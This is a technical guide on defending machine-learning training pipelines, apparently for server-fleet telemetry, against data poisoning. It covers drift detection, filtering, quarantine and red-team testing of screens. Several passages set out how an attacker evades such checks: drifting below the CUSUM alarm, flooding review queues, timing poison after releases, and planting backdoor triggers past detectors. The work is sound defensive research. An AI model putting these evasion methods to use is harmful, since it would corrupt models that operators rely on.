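A patient attacker may never cause a large difference between one week and the next. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for small shifts that persist. Let z be how far this week's average lies above the reference, in standard deviations of the weekly average. Each week the operator updates a running sum S:

new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5).

The allowance of 0.5 absorbs ordinary variation, and the sum never goes below zero, so quiet weeks don't build up a negative total that could hide a later shift. The operator raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts.

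Suppose an attacker moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the operator compares each week with a fixed reference set. Ignoring random variation, the sum develops like this:

| Week | Shift from the reference | Added this week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
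| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in week 15. If the operator refits the reference every week on the previous week's records, the measured shift is always 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 gives a negative number, so the sum stays at zero and no alarm comes, however far the average moves. Refitting less often may not help. If the operator refits every 13 weeks and restarts the sum each time, the sum climbs only to 3.6 before returning to zero.

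SAS, a maker of statistical software, says one of the main ways to choose the allowance and the alarm level is by the average number of readings before an alarm, both with and without a shift. In an example from SigmaXL, another software maker, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 4.77 give one false alarm in about 370 readings. At that rate, a single weekly measurement gives a false alarm about once every seven years, but 20,000 weekly measurements give about 54 a week. The calculation assumes that readings are independent and follow a bell curve around a steady average.

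An attacker who knows the settings can shift the weekly average by 0.5 of its standard deviation and stop there. The sum would then grow only through random variation, and the alarm would take about 38 weeks on average. This shift is tiny compared with the spread of individual records. The test is most effective against attackers who need to move the average a long way.

### What a fixed reference costs

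A fixed reference set becomes outdated as the system changes. If new cooling equipment lowers the average by two standard deviations, the downward sum passes 5 in the fourth week and keeps growing until somebody replaces the reference set. Even if genuine records settle only 0.6 standard deviations above the old average, the upward sum gains 0.1 a week and passes 5 in week 51. Engineers who learn to ignore these false alarms may also miss a real attack.

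CUSUM can also perform poorly when the normal level wanders. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually became corrupted. Each robot had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. A monitor raised an alarm when the prediction errors became unusual. The model was never trained on the corrupted readings, so the study concerns monitoring rather than poisoned training.

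Hong used four robots and ran 80 episodes of 1,000 steps for each condition, with drift starting at step 300. The main monitors were threshold detectors, which compared prediction errors with those from before the drift. They missed steady drift below a certain rate and nearly always detected it above that rate. CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of cases without drift. Hong attributes this to CUSUM assuming steady noise, when the normal level of the prediction errors varied over time. The paper doesn't give the CUSUM settings, so the figure illustrates the risk of that assumption but is little help in estimating how often a well-calibrated test would fail on disk temperatures.

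None of the detectors flagged drift that swung regularly up and down. Hong argues that the swings cancel out, but they may also have been too small to detect. At the same nominal strength, the steady drift grew at every step and ended up 700 times as large as the swinging drift at its peak.

At one drift intensity, the single-legged Hopper robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had raised an alarm by then.

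Hinder and colleagues explain mathematically how a detector that compares windows of data can miss some repeating changes. If it compares two consecutive one-week windows, both contain one Monday and one weekend, so it doesn't flag an established weekly pattern. In pressure data from a water network, one-day windows flagged the weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged a real leak. But once both one-week windows contain false records that arrive every Monday, the detector misses those too.

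Combining detectors leaves fewer such gaps, since a change goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. A fleet operator could compare each week with the previous one to find sudden changes, with the same season last year to allow for weather and load, and with a fixed reference to find slow changes. After a verified change such as the new cooling, the operator should build a new reference from recently inspected servers, so that data an attacker has already poisoned doesn't become part of it.

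### Detectors that watch a model's errors

Another family of drift detectors monitors the model's mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) checks for a significant rise in the error rate. Its successor, EDDM, measures the distance between consecutive errors, which makes it better at detecting gradual change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and checks whether it can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. The Page–Hinkley test accumulates the differences between current and past accuracy, much as CUSUM accumulates shifts.

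These methods need correct labels soon after each prediction. For a fault predictor, labels showing whether a server failed may arrive days later, and an attacker who controls the server can supply false ones. If the false labels match the model's predictions, the measured error stays low.

The automatic response to an alarm can make matters worse. In the usual setup, as Korycki and Krawczyk describe it, the system starts collecting recent records after a first warning, and after a full alarm it replaces the model with one trained on them. An attacker who can trigger both may cause the new model to learn mostly from recent, poisoned records. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model, although an attacker chooses changes with that model in mind.

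Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested such detectors on IoTID20, a dataset of traffic from networked household devices. Five classifiers learned from the records as they arrived. The researchers poisoned the training records with either random wrong labels or random noise of up to 10% of each measurement's range, and varied the share of poisoned records from none to all. They focused on the detector EDDM because it raised the most alarms.

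Alarms were a poor sign of poisoning. EDDM raised 13 alarms for several classifiers when the data contained no poison. With noise in 40% of the records, one classifier had 24 alarms, only one of which coincided with a poisoned record. In the tests with wrong labels, no alarm coincided with a wrongly labeled record.

The counts of coincidences are hard to interpret, though. If 40% of the records are poisoned, about ten alarms should fall on poisoned records by chance, but only one did. When every label was wrong, any alarm on a training record would have fallen on a poisoned one, but none did. The alarms may have come from a separate set of test records.

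Some classifiers had also learned very little. The simplest one had the same accuracy, precision and F1 score as a model that always predicts the most common class, both without poison and with 40% wrong labels. Its mistakes and its 13 alarms were therefore the same in both cases. The study supports its conclusion that a drift alarm isn't proof of poisoning, but it is weak evidence about how often the two coincide.

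### Poisoning a drift detector for malware

Drift detectors can also select individual records that differ from the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent, alongside a malware classifier. They used two collections of harmless and malicious programs, Bodmas and Androzoo. An analyst inspected the 500 most unusual programs from a later month, which was 8% of that month's programs in Bodmas and 12% in Androzoo. To succeed, a malicious program had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

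The attacker knew 10% of the original training programs and contributed harmless, correctly labeled programs that contained a backdoor trigger. Against the classifier alone, 100 of these programs in a Bodmas training set of more than 22,000 let 87% to 100% of malware with the trigger pass, averaged over 30 runs.

When the drift detectors relied on an autoencoder, adding more poisoned programs could lower the attack's overall success rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to rebuild all those programs accurately but can't fit them all near the centre of the harmless class, so it places programs with the trigger further away. In one test on Bodmas, the average anomaly score of malware with the trigger rose from 504 to 1,016 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder on the same data, the scores fell slightly, so an operator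 can't count on this effect.

The experiment also assumed that every program added at retraining was poisoned, which probably exaggerates the attacker's influence. But the defender retrained on the most unusual new programs to keep up with real drift, so an attacker could get a program into the training set by making it look unusual. A fleet operator who prioritizes unusual telemetry records at retraining gives attackers the same opportunity.

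### Change logs

The operator can't determine the cause from the distribution alone, so they need other evidence. A change log, which records when releases, configuration edits and hardware replacements happened, is a good place to start.

Kumar, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Praxium*. Their system records when each software package is installed and monitors the telemetry for anomalies. When it finds one, it checks recent installations on the affected service and on connected services. For each installation, it uses the earlier data to estimate what the measurements would have been without it, then selects the installation with the largest statistically significant effect.

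In each of nine trials on a small social network built for testing, the researchers made five installations two to ten minutes apart, one of which contained a fault. Praxium identified the right one every time. Guessing would succeed in all nine about once in two million attempts, so the method works under these conditions. But the faults were artificial, the model covered only 32 program instances, and every trial included a faulty installation. The trials didn't test how often Praxium would attribute a change to an installation when someone else had caused it, which an operator who suspects poisoning needs to know.

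An attacker can also time false records to begin just after a release. Releasing to some servers first helps expose this. Suppose disk errors rise from 2.0 to 3.1 an hour on updated servers and from 2.0 to 2.1 on the others. The release then plausibly explains 1.0 of the 1.1 increase on the updated servers. If the same rise appears on servers without the update, the release doesn't fully explain it. The release log has to be protected from the attacker, who could otherwise add a false entry to make poisoned data look like the effect of a release.

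### Who moved, and in which direction

The operator should next find out which senders account for the shift. If the fleet's average temperature falls by 0.4 °C, every server may be slightly cooler, or 40 servers may be reporting 20 °C less than before. Comparing each server with its own history separates the two cases. A shift on only a few servers is more suspicious, but a trial release or a faulty batch of disks can also cause one, so the operator should check whether the affected servers have something like this in common. When the data comes from public accounts, a broad shift is less reassuring, because one person may control thousands of them.

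If the servers report that they are cooler but independent sensors in the racks show no change, something is wrong with the reports. This mismatch doesn't distinguish an attacker from a software update that converts temperatures incorrectly.

The operator can also check whether the suspect records shift predictions towards one outcome, by training the model with and without them and comparing the two versions' predictions for a few thousand trusted records. If 50 predictions change and 48 of them go from "about to fail" to "healthy", the shift would benefit someone who wants faults to go unnoticed. Genuine drift can also be one-sided, for example when a more reliable type of disk arrives, so the operator should check whether the servers now predicted to be healthy have such disks.

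No single clue is enough to identify poisoning, partly because it is much rarer than ordinary change. In an invented example, one drift alarm in 200 is due to an attack, and 90% of attacks but only 5% of genuine changes affect a small group of servers. An alarm limited to a small group then has about an 8% chance of being an attack. If the change log also has no matching entry, as in 80% of attacks and 10% of genuine changes, the chance rises to 42%. If the rack sensors also fail to confirm the shift, as in all attacks and 20% of genuine changes, it reaches 78%. This calculation treats the three clues as independent. An unlogged update that breaks the temperature readings on one hardware type would produce all three, so the real chance of an attack would be lower.

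## What filtering does to genuine rare events

The simplest way to handle flagged records is to delete them all. Deleting routine records does little harm, because a model trained on data from half a million healthy disks learns almost nothing from one more. But operators build fault and intrusion models to recognise uncommon events, and records of those events are the most likely to get a high anomaly score.

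### Why a score can't tell a rare fault from a planted record

Suppose one type of disk controller sometimes fails with almost no warning. Read errors and temperature stay normal, and only the response time rises slightly. The records of these quiet failures look much like records from healthy servers but are labeled "failed". An attacker who wants the model to raise so many false alarms that engineers stop responding can make captured servers send healthy-looking records labeled "failed". If the attacker has seen a real quiet failure, they can copy its response times too.

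Detectors that use training loss or distance from the centre of the "failed" class give high scores to both poisoned records and genuine rare events. If a poisoned record contains exactly the same values as a genuine one, no threshold can separate them.

The operator wants to know the probability that a record x is poison. By Bayes' rule this is

νq(x) / [νq(x) + (1 − ν)p(x)],

where ν is the attacker's share, p(x) is how common records like x are among genuine ones, and q(x) is how common they are among the attacker's. An anomaly score is in effect an estimate of how small p(x) is. It contains no information about q(x), which depends on the attacker's plans. A rare fault has a small p(x) by definition, so its records score high even when nobody is attacking.

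### One week's records from the fleet

In one week, the 2,000 servers send 1,000,000 records. Thirty servers have the faulty controller and send 1,000 genuine records of quiet failures. The 40 captured servers send 2,000 false records of quiet failures along with their other records. The filter flags 90% of the false records, 60% of the genuine records of quiet failures and 1% of everything else.

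| Kind of record | Sent | Flagged | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Rare fault | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Everything else | 997,000 | 9,970 | 987,030 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,370 | 987,630 |

The filter catches nine tenths of the poison, but only 14.6% of the records it flags are poisoned (1,800 / 12,370). Genuine records outnumber poisoned ones by about 500 to 1, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The false alarm rate over all genuine records is 1.06%, close to the intended 1%. An operator who monitors only that figure won't see that the filter has removed 60% of the records of one kind of fault.

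An adaptive attacker, like the kind Koh and colleagues simulated, might reduce the share of poisoned records the filter catches from 90% to 30%. Of the 11,170 records the filter flags, 600 (5.4%) would then be poisoned, and it would still remove 600 genuine fault records.

In that case filtering makes the data on quiet failures worse. The ratio of false to true records rises from 2 to 1 before filtering to 3.5 to 1 afterwards, with 1,400 false records and 400 true ones left. Filtering improves this ratio only if it removes a larger fraction of the poison than of the genuine fault records, so here it would have to remove more than 60% of the poison.

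### When removing a record is worth it

Let p be the probability that a flagged record is poison, C_p the cost of keeping a poisoned record, and C_r the cost of losing a genuine one. Keeping the record has an expected cost of pC_p, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_r. Removal is cheaper when

pC_p > (1 − p)C_r, which rearranges to p > C_r / (C_p + C_r).

If keeping a poisoned record does as much harm as losing a genuine one, the operator should remove only records that are more likely than not to be poison. At p = 14.6%, removal reduces total harm only if a poisoned record does at least about six times as much harm as the loss of a genuine one (10,570 / 1,800 = 5.9). With the adaptive attacker, a poisoned record has to do about 18 times as much.

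A single value of C_r does not distinguish routine records from rare ones. If losing a routine record does 1 unit of harm and losing a fault record does 50, then deleting all the flagged records, which include 9,970 routine records and 600 fault records, does 600 × 50 + 9,970 = 39,970 units of harm. Deletion is therefore worthwhile only if each poisoned record would have done more than 22 units of harm.

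Separating the flagged records by event type improves the decision. If none of the 9,970 other records is labelled as a quiet failure, the operator can return all of these routine records to training. The remaining 2,400 are 75% poison, and deleting them is worthwhile if each poisoned record does more than about 17 units of harm. This threshold is lower than it would be without the separation.

The rule assumes that every poisoned record does the same harm, which is often untrue. If a backdoor needs 250 records, as in the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, cutting 2,000 poisoned records to 200 defeats it, but cutting them to 1,400 may achieve nothing. Genuine records also vary in value. A model may learn a fault almost as well from 400 examples as from 1,000, but cutting five examples to two could matter a great deal.

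### Why models depend on their rarest examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analyzes theoretically how much rare examples reduce a model's error when data is long-tailed, meaning that many kinds of record are each rare but together make up a substantial part of the total. In a training set of n records, some kinds appear only once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all future data, learning its label reduces the error by about 1/n. If it is far rarer than that, learning it reduces the error by almost nothing. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so if it ignores apparent outliers, it will also ignore some useful examples.

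Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

(lowest achievable error) + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n records. In his example there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a model that learns none of these single records has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

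The bound applies to any learning procedure, including a filter followed by training, provided the model gets the removed examples wrong. It assumes that the model can't infer the label of a rare kind of record from the other records. A fault predictor that can recognise a new controller fault because it resembles an old one would lose less.

The basic result also assumes that labels are correct. Feldman extends it to noisy labels, but only where the observed label is more likely to be right than any other label. The theory therefore supports keeping odd records when most of them are genuine. In the fleet, two thirds of the quiet failures are false, so fitting them all would be a mistake.

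#### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined memorisation of a training example as how much more likely a model is to give the example's label after training with it than without it. Measuring this by removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% samples of the training data. For each example, they then compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

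On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of examples were removed at random. The memorised examples included unusual but valid pictures as well as mislabelled ones.

They then looked for single training examples that strongly affected particular test examples. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training example had a strong effect. Removing the training images in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

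Some of the effect comes from near-duplicate photographs, which are common in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang report that these account for nearly all the strongest pairs. But more than 80% of the pairs they found were weaker, and most of those were similar pictures from different sets. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, whose digits vary little. A fleet of identical servers with a few common faults may be more like MNIST, while a fleet with dozens of hardware types and hundreds of fault codes may be more like CIFAR-100.

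*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, such as two uncommon faults on a server at once. But keeping everything unusual isn't safe either. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that a model tends to memorise useless and mislabelled examples as strongly as useful ones, so the degree of memorisation doesn't identify the records worth keeping. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, adds that memorising errors can harm a model when much of the data is wrong.

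### What poisoning defences do to small groups

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage that a poisoning filter does to small groups. They tested EPIC, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's method for dropping images that push the network in unusual directions. EPIC repeatedly picks representative images from each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar effect on training, and drops any representative with no other images assigned to it. This is more selective than dropping the examples with the highest loss, which removed more clean images and missed the poison that mattered in Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's tests.

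One test used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, and the smallest group is water birds on land. The other used a tenth of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with blond men as the smallest group. EPIC removed pictures in the smallest group at about the same rate as poisoned ones. That group eventually lost most of its pictures, while the large groups lost far less.

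The table compares EPIC as designed with a version modified to keep every under-represented example. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst.

| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, small groups exempt | Worst-group accuracy, EPIC as designed | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% → 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% → 94.2% |
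| Waterbirds, Witches' Brew | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% → 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% → 94.0% |

On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell 14 percentage points while overall accuracy rose slightly, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the damage. The Waterbirds results are less certain because each figure is an average of only three runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. All four results are in the same direction, though. EPIC stopped the attacks in most of these tests, so the harm to the small groups has to be weighed against that benefit.

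Removing records can also do little harm. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) filtered out 10% of CC3M, a web collection of captioned images, and retrained a model on the rest. Performance on clean data hardly changed. Web collections contain a lot of noise, so many of the discarded images were probably of little use. The measurement was also an average, which might not reveal the loss of a rare kind of image.

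Robust training doesn't avoid the problem, because it often works by limiting the effect of any one example. Feldman cites earlier results in which differentially private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which vary more. His theory predicts that such losses are largest for uncommon groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also report lower accuracy on small groups when a server used robust methods, such as the median, to combine contributions from many participants.

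### The ozone hole

The best-known story about discarded outliers concerns the Antarctic ozone hole. In the popular version, told in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists had programmed a computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They discovered the low ozone values only when they went back to the data after the British scientist Joe Farman and his colleagues published their own measurements in May 1985.

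Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, gave a different account in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). He wrote that the software flagged satellite readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, but never threw them away. The limit was reasonable, since nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

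Processing ran about nine months late, so the October 1983 readings reached the team only in mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that the team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, and compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal value of about 300 units, but its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists later withdrew the figures.

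Correct readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite data. In December, the team submitted a summary to a conference held the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference. Pawan Bhartia, who presented the satellite results, says in Hansen's *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012) that the team waited because it wanted to be sure the effect was real.

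These accounts come from people with a reputation to defend, but the conference summary predates Farman's paper. In a passage that a reader quotes below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman later recalled that NASA had flagged something like 70% of its October data without anyone looking at it. But he also says there that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985, which also contradicts the popular version.

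The satellite's algorithm relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals between 200 and 650 units. None represented an ozone hole, so the software treated the hole as a probable error. A telemetry screen will also treat a new fault as a probable error if its reference set contains no example of it. NASA had kept the flagged readings, so the team could reprocess them with extended profiles. The delay came largely from a faulty independent source, and the British station's data, which would have corrected it, weren't in the shared archive. The station's scientists had asked NASA about low readings in October 1983, but there is no record that the question reached the satellite team.

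### Alternatives to deletion

#### Quarantine and review

NASA in effect quarantined its strange readings, holding them for review and possible return. The main drawback of quarantine is the time people spend on review. At two minutes each, the fleet's 12,370 flagged records would take 412 hours a week, enough work for about ten people. Grouping records by server reduces the load. The 2,400 flagged quiet failures come from 70 servers, 40 captured and 30 with faulty controllers, so reviewers can investigate 70 cases and look at a random sample of the rest.

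Reviewers need evidence from outside the records, since true and false records may be identical. They also need a way to return cleared records to training. If the training window is one week and a review takes three weeks, a cleared record will be too old to use unless the operator adds it manually.

An attacker can flood the queue. If the captured servers filled their other 18,000 records with absurd values, the number of flagged records would rise to about 30,000. Limiting how many records reviewers examine from each server would contain this. An attacker may also benefit from the delay, since someone testing a new intrusion method may need the detector to miss it for only a few weeks.

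#### Lower weight

The operator can instead train on flagged records but give each a weight w between 0 and 1. The table shows the effective number of records of each kind in the fleet example, counting a record with weight 0.1 as a tenth of a record.

| Weight of flagged records | Rare fault | Poison, 90% caught | Poison, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
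| 0.1 | 460 | 380 | 1,460 |
| 0 (deletion) | 400 | 200 | 1,400 |

Giving suspicious records lower weights is a compromise between keeping and deleting them, but it doesn't separate genuine rare events from poisoned records any better. It is most useful when a few copies of a fault record are much better than none. A neural network that trains until it fits every example may learn even the records with low weights, so the weights could matter less than the table suggests.

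An attacker can offset the lower weight by sending more records. At a weight of 0.1, ten times as many flagged records have the same effect, which is another reason to cap each sender. Poisoned records that pass the screen keep their full weight. The CC3M paper mentions the related option of training on both the "safe" and the "risky" data but treating them differently.

#### Thresholds by event type

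A separate threshold for quiet failures could limit the loss to 1%, or ten of the 1,000 records. Setting it requires confirmed examples, and rare events seldom have enough to measure a 1% false alarm rate. *RPP* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, found that existing defences work less well when some classes are much smaller than others, because the large classes dominate the statistics and the small ones give noisy signals.

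If the operator estimates the threshold from this week's unverified records, the attacker largely determines it, since two thirds of the quiet failures are false. Even with a good threshold, the attacker can label false records as the event type with the loosest limit. The event type should therefore come from a field that the sender can't set.

An attacker may also target a single type. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that reduce a classifier's performance on one chosen group without affecting its performance on the rest, using poison that follows the distribution of the training data. A threshold set for that group would let much of this poison through.

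#### Confirmation by an independent source

The network switch that connects a server to the others can show whether the server stopped responding. Suppose it confirms 95% of the genuine quiet failures and, because of unrelated restarts, wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. Of the 2,400 flagged quiet failures, it would confirm 570 genuine records and 36 false ones. About 6% of the confirmed records would be poison, compared with 98% of the unconfirmed ones. The switch separates genuine records from poison far better than the anomaly score did, because it provides information that the records don't contain.

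The attacker could shut down the captured servers for a while in response. The switch would then confirm all 1,800 false records, and 76% of the confirmed records would be poison. The attacker would lose some use of the servers and draw more attention to them. A technician could still expose the deception by finding that the controllers work.

An attacker who controls the second source can instead contradict true records to get them deleted. An honest source can also cast doubt on true records by mistake, as the South Pole readings show. If a record of a rare and serious event lacks confirmation, it is better to keep it in quarantine than to delete it.

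#### A protected collection of confirmed rare events

The operator can also keep a permanent collection of confirmed rare events and add it to every training set regardless of anomaly scores. If technicians have confirmed 600 records of the controller fault from earlier weeks, the model will have 1,000 examples even when the filter leaves only 400. A smaller collection can have the same effect if each record gets a higher weight.

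Choosing these records automatically is dangerous because it can select poison too. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, a method meant to help small groups by training one model, finding the examples it gets wrong, and giving them more weight when training a second. It picked out 95% to 97% of the smallest group, but also 98% to 100% of the poison. On CelebA, a backdoor worked 97.7% of the time when the method ran normally, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison from gaining weight.

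They also prove a limited theorem about why this happens. Suppose the first model gives the correct label a probability of 98% on its easiest group. If an attacker copies records from that group and switches their labels between the two classes, the model gives the false labels a probability of only 2%. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model gives the correct labels in every genuine group, however small, a higher probability than that, so the poison looks like the group whose labels the model predicts worst. This is a bigger problem for methods that add weight to difficult records than for filters, because a filter with a high enough threshold could remove this crude poison and keep the small groups. An attacker who copied less obvious records would evade such a filter.

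Combining a filter with extra weight for small groups didn't solve the problem in the experiments. Filter settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the small group's data, and looser settings left poison that the extra weight then amplified.

Giving small groups extra influence can also attract attackers. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) studied attacks on models trained to treat groups equally. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the more effective attacks placed most of their poisoned data in the smallest subgroup.

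A false record in the protected collection is worse than one in the ordinary stream, because it is not screened again and is used in every retraining. The operator should therefore admit a record only on physical or independent evidence, note who confirmed it and how, and limit how many records can come from one server. The operator should also review the collection periodically, because the model may learn something that is no longer true from a fault confirmed on hardware the fleet has retired.

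## Testing the screen and responding to an alarm

An operator can test how well a screen works by sending harmless false records through an isolated copy of the pipeline and retraining the model on whatever gets past. The exercise also shows how soon staff would notice a real attack and whether they could undo it.

### Describing the attacker before the test

A screen that catches 95% of the inserted records may be good enough against one attacker and useless against another. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The operator should write these down before the test starts. For the fleet of 2,000 servers, the description might be:

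- Access: append access through 40 captured servers, all of one hardware type
- Share: 2% of all records and 40% of the records about that type
- Knowledge: the screen's code, thresholds and reference set
- Aim: to make servers with a rising rate of disk errors pass as healthy
- Time: 12 weekly retraining rounds

Unless testers describe the attacker in writing before the test, they can easily choose afterwards whichever attacker the screen happened to stop. Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results routinely can't be compared because the experiments rest on different assumptions. An operator's spring and autumn tests won't be comparable either if the description changes between them.

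### Inserting harmless records in a copy of the pipeline

The copy needs its own storage and collection of models, with no route back to production. As a second safeguard, the false records can describe something that doesn't exist in the fleet, such as an event code that no program writes. If one leaks, the production model learns about a code that no real record will contain. But the screen may catch an invented code simply because it is new, so the operator also needs a test that uses ordinary fields. Isolation is the only protection in that test.

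The list of inserted records belongs in a separate file, because a visible marker in the records themselves would give the screen something to detect. Privacy researchers similarly add synthetic examples, called canaries, to training data and check whether the model's output reveals them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, canaries are deliberately easy to identify, which would make them too easy a test for a screen.

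Test machines should send the records through the ordinary collectors. Writing them straight into the training file would bypass the signature checks, the schema and the cap on each sender, so the test would cover only the anomaly scores. The routes that taint tracing has found are also worth testing.

Some tests should insert false records slowly. The operator replays 12 weeks of stored telemetry, adds a few false records to each week, and lets each weekly round update the model, the baseline and the thresholds as it would in production. A test with only one round can't show how the baseline shifts over time. If a round takes an hour, the replay takes 12 hours, but human reviewers can't work at that speed. They need a separate test in real time, with false cases added to their queue and kept out of training.

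The most demanding test of a screen is repeated attack by someone who knows how it works. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it. They note that researchers often do this less rigorously because it is difficult and time-consuming. They add that many defences look very powerful until somebody tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen. For an operator, a colleague who didn't build the screen is probably a better tester than its designer, who is likely to try attacks the design already covers. The number of attempts the tester needed is worth recording. A second tester who knows only what an outsider could learn can then show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

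### Measuring the model as well as the screen

After the last round, the operator compares the resulting model with one trained on the same weeks without the inserted false records. The table shows invented results for a test with 2,000 false records. The target cases are 200 trusted records from servers that had a rising error rate and later failed. The model trained with neither false records nor a screen misclassifies 20 of them as healthy.

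| Measure | No screen | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records left, of 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Target cases called healthy, of 200 | 170 | 160 | 24 |
| Rare controller faults recognised, of 100 | 80 | 78 | 52 |
| False alarms per reviewer per day | 0 | 60 | 490 |
| Weeks until somebody noticed | Not noticed | 7 | 2 |

The loose threshold removes 70% of the false records, but the model still makes nearly all the mistakes the attacker wanted. Conversely, with a robust training method, many false records might get through and change nothing.

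The strict threshold protects the target cases, but the model no longer recognises 28 of the 80 controller faults it used to recognise. Each kind of rare event needs its own row, because this loss would barely change the overall accuracy. If a kind has only five test records, the operator should give the count, since a single mistake changes the percentage by 20 points.

The acceptable false alarm rate, α, depends on staffing. At an α of 1%, the fleet would produce 9,800 false alarms a week. Four reviewers working five days a week would each get 490 a day, which is more than 16 hours of work at two minutes per alarm. A reviewer with six hours a day for reviews can handle 180, which limits α to about 0.37% unless the operator groups records into cases. A threshold that produces roughly that rate would be sensible to try next.

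Vassilev and colleagues advise evaluating all such attributes together and plotting them against each other. One setting is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither threshold in the table is clearly better than the other, so the operator has to decide how many missed controller faults to accept in exchange for the protection.

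Retraining also changes predictions by chance, so the operator should train several clean versions with different random seeds. If these versions classify anywhere from 16 to 25 of the target cases as healthy, the strict screen's count of 24 is not evidence of remaining damage.

An average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out attacks that were never detected. If the staff notice six of ten slow attacks after an average of three weeks and never notice the other four, the operator should report the four misses alongside the average. The operator should also count how many model versions went into service before each discovery.

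### What a clean result proves

If a screen misses a fraction m of attacks, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

If a screen's miss rate is m = 1%, the probability that it gets through n = 300 trials without a miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher miss rate makes this even less likely. If the screen misses nothing in 300 trials, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3/n.

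| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

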